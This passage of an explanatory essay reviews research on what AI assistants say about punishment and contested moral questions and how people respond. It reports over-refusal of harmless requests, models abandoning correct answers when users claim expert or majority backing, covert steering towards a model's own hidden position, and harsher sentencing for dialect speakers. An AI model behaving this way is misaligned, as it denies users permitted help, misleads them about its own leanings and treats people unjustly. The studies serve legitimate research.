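The argument also depends on people agreeing about what offenders deserve. Robinson and Robert Kurzban reported in 2007 that people ranked 24 short descriptions of conduct, most of them crimes, in almost the same order of seriousness. But people can agree that robbery is worse than theft and still disagree about whether a robber deserves two years or ten. Donald Braman, Dan Kahan and David Hoffman added in 2010 that agreement breaks down on crimes that divide people culturally, such as drug offences.

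Christopher Slobogin and Lauren Brinkley-Rubinstein (2013) tested several of the argument's assumptions. They found that people would often depart from deserved punishment to prevent crime, and they found only weak support for the claim about compliance. No study has shown how much crime a particular departure from public opinion causes, so an assistant should treat the argument as plausible but unproven.

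A law that follows public intuition can also be unjust. Many white Americans once thought it just to punish black people more harshly, and a law that reflected this view would have been unjust even if it made white Americans more willing to obey the law. Robinson and Darley accept that a community's intuitions can be wrong, and suggest that reformers try to change people's minds before the law moves far from their views.

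### What language models say about punishment

Few studies have tested what language models say about sentencing or the death penalty, and studies on registries are even harder to find. The best-known result concerns bias. In 2024 Valentin Hofmann and colleagues asked several models, including GPT-4, to choose between life imprisonment and death for a defendant who had committed first-degree murder. Apart from the crime, the models were given only something the defendant had said. They chose death in 27.7% of cases when he spoke African American English and 22.8% when he spoke standard American English.

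Newer models have replaced the models in the study, and the study doesn't show what an assistant would tell a user who asks about the death penalty. But it does show why testing stated opinions isn't enough. A model could give a balanced account of capital punishment and still treat two defendants differently because of how they speak, which is unjust on any view of what people deserve.

### An answer about registries

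Suppose a user asks, "Do sex offender registries work, and should we keep them?" An assistant could reply:

> It depends on the kind of register. Registers that only the police can see may prevent some offences. The evidence on public ones is mixed. They may deter some people from a first offence, but they may also make people already listed more likely to reoffend. Banning registered people from living near schools doesn't seem to help. If you mainly want fewer offences, there's a reasonable case for keeping the police register and limiting what's public. If you think parents have a right to know, or that offenders deserve to be exposed, you might want to keep the register public anyway. Either way, a register can't tell you who is safe with a child, because many people who abuse children have never been convicted.

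The first paragraph answers the factual question separately for each policy and uses "may" where the evidence comes largely from one study. The second links each conclusion to what the user values. The warning at the end is useful whatever the user thinks of registries. Zgoba and Mitchell cite a New York study in which first-time offenders accounted for about 95% of arrests for sexual offences.

If the user replies that offenders deserve to be exposed regardless of the studies, the assistant can ask how long they deserve it and whether a man convicted at 19 should still be listed on the website at 60.

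## What assistants say when tested, and how people respond

Researchers study what assistants usually say by asking several models the same questions many times. This testing is needed because a developer's rules describe what an assistant should say, and a screenshot shows only one answer. Other researchers have tested whether the answers change people's minds.

### Dilemmas that unite or divide people

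*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Moral Dilemma Dataset, built from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict in their lives and strangers say who is in the wrong. In one post, someone with two children asks whether it is all right not to pay for a brother's graduate school. The dataset contains 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 human judgements. An AI model first rewrote each post so that the tested models would be less likely to recognise it or side with the narrator.

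Russo and colleagues asked ten models about each dilemma as many times as there were human judgements, then compared the share of each model's answers that called the behaviour acceptable with the share of human judgements that did. If 70% of people and 90% of a model's answers called it acceptable, the gap would be 20 percentage points. The average gap was about 25 points for the GPT models and 28 for the Claude models. It was small when nearly everyone on the forum agreed, but rose to about 34 points for the GPT models when people were split about evenly, because models often gave the same verdict almost every time.

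Much of this pattern is arithmetic. A model that always takes the majority's side will have a gap of 5 points when 95% of people agree and 45 points when only 55% do. A sensible friend who gave consistent advice would produce the same result, so a larger gap doesn't show that the models judge hard cases badly. The practical problem is that a user whose question splits people 55 to 45 may get a firm verdict and never learn that almost half of people would disagree with it.

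The models also gave a narrower range of reasons. Their ten most common values, such as autonomy and care, made up 82% of all the values they mentioned, while people's ten most common made up 35%. Autonomy alone made up 22% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. When Russo and colleagues prompted models with values that people tend to raise on each topic, the match with human judgements improved by 64%, so a developer could get an assistant to describe more of the disagreement than it does by default.

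Reddit users are not a random sample of any public. The dilemmas are also unusual, because the researchers kept only the 7% of posts that no longer looked like forum posts after being rewritten.

### Comparisons with experts and with the public

Models also match specialists best on questions that specialists agree about. *Silicon Experts* (Gürdal and Torul, 2026) tested 15 models on 885 statements about economic policy that a panel of leading economists had already rated. The best model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, chose the economists' most common answer 65% of the time, and the worst, Grok 4.1, did so 45% of the time. Models were less accurate on recent statements, but most of the difference disappeared once Gürdal and Torul accounted for how much the economists disagreed.

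The models almost never chose "strongly agree", which the economists chose 13% of the time, yet they rated their confidence at 7.5 out of 10 on average, compared with 5.8 for the economists. A user who sees only the mild wording could underestimate how confident the model rated itself. The prompt told each model to answer as an expert economist, so the study measures how well models reproduce economists' views, and an ordinary user might get different answers.

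In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing what a model does when experts and the public differ. They asked four models, including GPT-4o, to vote on policies. On five subjects with a strong expert consensus, such as vaccination and genetically modified food, every model voted with the experts. On contested subjects such as immigration, the models' votes leaned liberal.

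The researchers then invented 100 American voters and asked the models either to predict each person's vote or to estimate which result would serve that person best. Support for restricting carbon emissions was 75% when the models predicted votes and nearly 100% when they weighed long-term interests. Support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%. The same instruction moved the carbon votes towards an expert consensus but the immigration votes only towards the models' own default. A developer who tells an assistant to act in people's best interests may therefore get answers that reflect expert knowledge on some questions and the model's politics on others. Because the voters were invented, the study can't measure how far the models differ from real people.

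On some moral questions, models match neither the public nor any standard theory. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) tested models on two ideas, both accepted by utilitarians: that we may harm some people to help more, and that a stranger's welfare matters as much as a friend's. Models tended to strongly reject the first and strongly endorse the second. The comparison group was only 282 people, but a survey of 15,420 people in ten Latin American countries gave similar averages.

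A few studies put the same moral cases to models, ordinary people and specialists. *Are LLMs complicated ethical dilemma analyzers?* (2025) collected an expert answer and four non-expert answers to each dilemma. The experts' answers were far more detailed, so comparing them with the others may partly measure thoroughness. In *Discerning What Matters* (2025), people and models analysed 12 new scenarios, and the researchers used answers from nine professional philosophers. Lazar, a philosopher who worked on the study, writes in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* that judges who didn't know who had written each answer rated the models' at least as highly as the humans'. The models did relatively worse when the researchers added irrelevant detail, though such detail barely affected them in a later test with 1,000 cases.

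These studies test who reasons better, so they don't show whether a current assistant agrees with clinicians or with the public about people attracted to children, or how it would answer the question McCormick put to Gemini. The wider literature has a related weakness. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar's *Beyond Verdicts* reviewed 69 papers that test models' moral competence and found that 75% scored answers against a reference standard, such as a crowd's opinion or an expert's. If the crowd and the expert disagree, the choice of standard decides which models do well. Only 15% of the papers assessed whether an answer was reasonable even if it didn't match the standard.

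### What happens when the user cites experts or the majority

An assistant might favour either experts or the public on principle. It might also agree with whichever the user mentions. Kim and Flanigan (2026) tested nine models for this in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* and called what they found "directional blindness".

Each question had two possible answers. The researchers recorded a model's answer, then asked the question again with a note above it. The strongest notes said either that leading experts had declared one option the only correct answer, or that nearly everyone had chosen it. No note gave a reason. Some pointed to the right answer and others to the wrong one.

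A good model would correct its mistakes when the note is right and keep its correct answers when the note is wrong. Kim and Flanigan divide the rate at which a model corrects wrong answers by the rate at which it abandons right ones. On factual questions, GPT-4o corrected 20.9% of its wrong answers and abandoned 6.4% of its right ones, a ratio of about 3.3. The average ratio for the nine models was 1.58 on factual questions and 1.04 on moral ones, which means that on moral questions the notes led models to abandon right answers at about the same rate as they corrected wrong ones.

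| Share of answers that changed | Note cites experts | Note cites the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Factual: wrong answer corrected | 44% | 40% |
| Factual: right answer abandoned | 33% | 27% |
| Moral: "wrong" answer corrected | 39% | 35% |
| Moral: "right" answer abandoned | 40% | 34% |

The moral ratio may reflect a fault in the test. The answers counted as correct came from ETHICS, a set of moral questions that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2021 and tried to keep uncontroversial. Without any note, the models matched those answers 50.3% of the time, which is about chance, and GPT-4o matched them 48.6% of the time. A capable model should do much better on clear cases. Even on questions where at least seven of the nine models agreed, they matched the ETHICS answer only about 51% of the time.

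If the official answers are unrelated to how the models judge, the two kinds of note are equivalent, since each just contradicts the model's earlier answer. The ratio will then almost certainly be close to 1. The labels might be wrong, or converting them to a two-option format might have scrambled them. In either case, the study doesn't show that models can't tell good moral pressure from bad.

The overall rate of change doesn't depend on the labels, and it is worrying by itself. Strong notes about experts changed about 40% of moral answers, and strong notes about the majority changed about 34%. The rate ranged from roughly one answer in seven for GPT-4o to about two in three for the smaller GPT-4o-mini. A model like this would be deferring to whoever claimed the support of experts or the public, rather than to experts or the public themselves. It could tell one user that needle exchange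 is right because experts supposedly favour it, and tell the next that it is wrong because most people supposedly oppose it.

Agreement among experts can be a good reason to reconsider a factual belief, but a user's unsupported claim that experts agree is weak evidence that they do, and even weaker evidence when the question is moral.

Asking the models to reason for a sentence or two before answering raised the share of "right" moral answers they abandoned from 37% to 51%. Telling them to judge independently cut that share to 16% but reduced helpful corrections just as much. The models were mostly small or older, and a one-letter answer is easier to reverse than a paragraph of advice, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often a current assistant would give way in conversation.

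### Advice that leans towards the model's own side

Models can also push users towards their own positions. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, tested six recent models on 220 questions without an agreed answer, covering public policy, moral dilemmas, etiquette, software choices and how far to trust AI. They first made each model choose a side and treated that choice as the model's own position, though a forced choice need not reflect anything like a belief. Then, in new conversations, they either asked the model to argue for a given side or had a user who leaned one way ask for help thinking the question through.

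Two other models scored each reply from −4 to +4, with positive scores if it favoured the tested model's own side. The researchers then compared the scores for replies to two users who leaned in opposite directions. The average of the two users' scores measures the pull of the model's side, and half the difference measures the pull of the user's. Grok 4.6, for example, chose the side against cancelling student debt, and argued for that side both to a user who favoured cancellation and to one who opposed it. It scored +4 both times, so the pull of its own side was 4 and the pull of the user's was 0. A model that fully agreed with each user would have scored −4 with the first and +4 with the second, so the pull of its own side would have been 0 and the pull of the user's 4.

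All six models could argue either side almost perfectly when told to. Anthropic's test of even-handedness, which compares paired requests from opposite sides, measures much the same skill. But when users asked for help with policy questions, the models behaved very differently:

| Model | Pull of its own side | Pull of the user's side | Replies with no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 3% |
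| Ministral 14B | 0.3 | 3.0 | 25% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.3 | 2.8 | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.2 | 2.8 | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 89% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0.0 | 0.6 | 88% |

When users said only that they were leaning towards a view, GPT-5.6 Terra's answers moved most of the way towards it. This fits badly with OpenAI's rule that only an explicit instruction should override objectivity. Claude Sonnet 5 usually gave no verdict, which is close to the reticence Anthropic asks for on heated political issues. On average, the user's view affected Grok's answers about as much as Grok's own position did. Pradhan and colleagues describe Grok as overriding the user, but the student debt example is an extreme case.

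The models pushed their own side hardest on moral dilemmas and least on policy. This isn't always a fault. In one dilemma, a business executive can secretly read a competitor's confidential plans before a big investment. Claude Sonnet 5 argued against using the information even when the user leaned towards it, as a good friend would. The scoring doesn't separate advice like this from pressure on an open question, such as whether someone should end a strained friendship.

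The models rarely told users that they had a side. When the user leaned against the model's position, 46% of replies criticised the user's view one-sidedly, compared with 16% when the user agreed with the model. Of all the critical replies, 85% never presented a view as the model's own. Pradhan and colleagues call this covert steering. The term fits replies that are presented as tests of the user's reasoning but are harsher when the model disagrees. It fits Grok less well, because users can see that a reply such as "No, governments should not cancel student debt" takes a side.

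A model that declines to give a verdict may still have a strong leaning. Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B look almost identical in the table, but when forced to choose on the policy questions, Muse took a strong position on 73% and Sonnet on 4%. The researchers could also detect a leaning in the internal activity of the three models they could inspect. Ministral mostly agreed with users about policy, yet a simple statistical test of its activity predicted which side it would have chosen with 88% accuracy, against 53% for a baseline guess. When the researchers altered this activity in Qwen and Ministral, their advice reversed.

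Pradhan and colleagues looked for a comparable evaluation of advice on contested moral questions and found none, so nobody has confirmed these results with another method. Each type of request used one English wording and a single exchange. Models scored the replies, and their scores were not checked against human ratings.

Different assistants may also push users in different directions. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) asked eight models 42 questions about matters such as human nature and the source of morality. The models agreed on only about half of the 119 possible positions. No comparable figures exist for people, so it is unclear whether the models differ from each other more or less than their users do.

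### Whether people defer to an assistant

Howell's imaginary app, Google Morals, worried philosophers because its users would adopt moral beliefs without understanding them. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports three experiments in Britain that tested whether people treat a chatbot this way. In a typical dilemma, someone has promised to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then finds they could get $300 for it online.

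In the first experiment, 189 people read advice that GPT-4o wrote in favour of either the selfish or the unselfish choice. Half were told it came from ChatGPT, and half that it came from a man with a doctorate in philosophy. Those who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish on a 100-point scale. The supposed source made no clear difference to how much the advice influenced them, even though they rated the philosopher as more reliable.

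In the second experiment, 490 people gave an answer to a dilemma, chatted with a bot called AdviceAI, and then answered again after reading its advice. For half of them, the researchers made the bot absurd. When someone asked about teammates who weren't doing their share, it suggested interpretive dance and potted plants. People rated this version far lower, but its advice on the dilemma changed their answers about as much as the sensible version's did.

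In the third experiment, all 663 people got a recommendation to make the selfish choice, but the reasons for it varied. Some people read good reasons, some read only a summary of the situation, and some read nonsense, such as a warning that laptops become sentient and feel underappreciated. The recommendation without reasons moved people about 7 points towards selfishness, and good reasons did not work significantly better. The nonsense moved people about 7 points the other way.

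Landes and colleagues reasonably conclude that people follow a recommendation if the advice looks good enough, and reject it if they notice something plainly wrong. However, the summary without reasons still mentioned the higher price online, the main reason to break the promise, so it may have persuaded people partly by reminding them of it. The published averages also imply that good reasons moved people nearly 10 points, so reasons may have a small extra effect that the experiment could not confirm. The stakes were also low, and someone who accepts a chatbot's word about a laptop might not accept it about whether to report a brother to the police.

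Other studies also find that people follow moral advice from AI more readily than their stated opinion of it suggests. Myers and Everett reported in 2025 that people trust a human moral adviser more than an AI that gives the same advice. But in a study by Danica Dillion and colleagues, also from 2025, Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, thoughtful and correct than that of the philosopher who writes *The New York Times*' ethics column. In 2026 Sebastian Krügel and colleagues found, as Landes and colleagues did, that adding a justification did not make a chatbot's recommendation more persuasive.

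Evidence on policy questions is more encouraging. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans chat with one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, about either a policy topic or travel. The researchers compared the changes in people's views with those in four deliberative polls of the kind Fishkin devised. The chats about policy tended to move average opinion in the same direction as the polls had, while the chats about travel did not.

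This suggests that the models mostly passed on the kind of information and arguments that people find persuasive after hearing several sides. It doesn't prove that people thought the matter through, because someone who just accepted what the chatbot said could have reached the same opinion. The polls had also brought participants' views closer together, but the chats did not. Half of the topics were about how chatbots should behave, and none was about punishment, drugs or child protection.

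*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found no evidence that flattery from a chatbot resembling ChatGPT drives users' opinions further apart. Flattery could do this by making each user surer of what they already thought, and most of the 249 researchers surveyed for the study had predicted that it would. The estimated effect was a slight shift towards agreement, which could easily have been due to chance.

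### Perceived political slant

People's reactions also depend on whether they think an assistant is on their side. In 2025, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had about 10,000 Americans compare answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. People saw nearly all of the models as leaning left, and many Democrats agreed with Republicans on this. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, the answers expressed more ambivalence, people saw less slant in them, and Republicans became slightly more interested in using the models.

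Some users prefer more neutral answers, though the effect was modest. Perceived slant is also an imperfect measure of bias, because a developer could make an accurate answer look fairer by adding false balance.

Slant can also make people less willing to accept what experts know. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), GPT-4.1 tried to persuade Americans of views that academic economists share, over three rounds of conversation. It was less persuasive when people perceived it as politically biased. An assistant that lectures a user about what criminals deserve may therefore be less able to convince him of a trial result about reoffending, even if it reports the trial accurately.

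Some researchers think people should avoid using chatbots for political advice. Stephanie Brandl and colleagues tested several leading chatbots in February and March 2026 and concluded that they were biased, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* (2026). Brandl says users can hardly assess the information critically. Many people will ask anyway, so developers must still decide how their assistants should answer.

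### How the findings bear on each way of answering

An assistant that reports only the evidence has to keep reporting it when a user claims that experts say something else. On factual questions, the strongest notes in Kim and Flanigan's study made models abandon about a third of their correct answers, though GPT-4o abandoned far fewer. Better models were swayed less on factual questions, so this problem may shrink as models improve. The study found no such trend for moral answers, but that result is hard to interpret because the study's labels are doubtful.

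Presenting the main positions without choosing one takes more than leaving out a verdict. Muse Glimmer 30B almost never stated a view of its own, yet about a fifth of its replies across all subjects criticised the user's position one-sidedly. A developer can check for this by having users with opposite leanings ask the same question and comparing the replies. If only opponents of supervised consumption sites are told about the weaknesses in their case, the assistant isn't neutral, even if each answer looks balanced on its own.

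The experiments on deference matter most for an assistant that gives its own view. Giving reasons lets users check a judgement, but Landes and colleagues' results suggest that many users won't, at least when little is at stake. Warnings may not help much either. Pradhan and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues in which labels warning people that an AI was sycophantic changed what they thought of it without reliably reducing its influence. These findings strengthen the case for restraint on questions such as how much punishment a burglar deserves, where one model's view could influence many people. An assistant that does give a view should at least call it its own, so that the user knows there are others to ask.

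The models in Russo and colleagues' study agreed with people when nearly everyone shared a judgement, which is reassuring for the clearest cases. But a man looking for an excuse to abuse a child could write that leading experts now consider such abuse harmless, a claim similar to the notes that changed two in five moral answers. An assistant must still tell him that it is wrong. Developers should test for this directly, because an assistant that does well on ordinary dilemmas may still accept such a claim.

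A model can refuse often without being careful. Lazar describes an experiment in which users asked for help getting around unjust, illegitimate or absurd rules, where helping would have harmed nobody. For comparison, the researchers included requests that a model should refuse. The GPT models refused both kinds of request at nearly the same high rate. Grok helped with most of the harmless requests, but also with many of the harmful ones. Claude and Gemini were noticeably better at telling the two apart.
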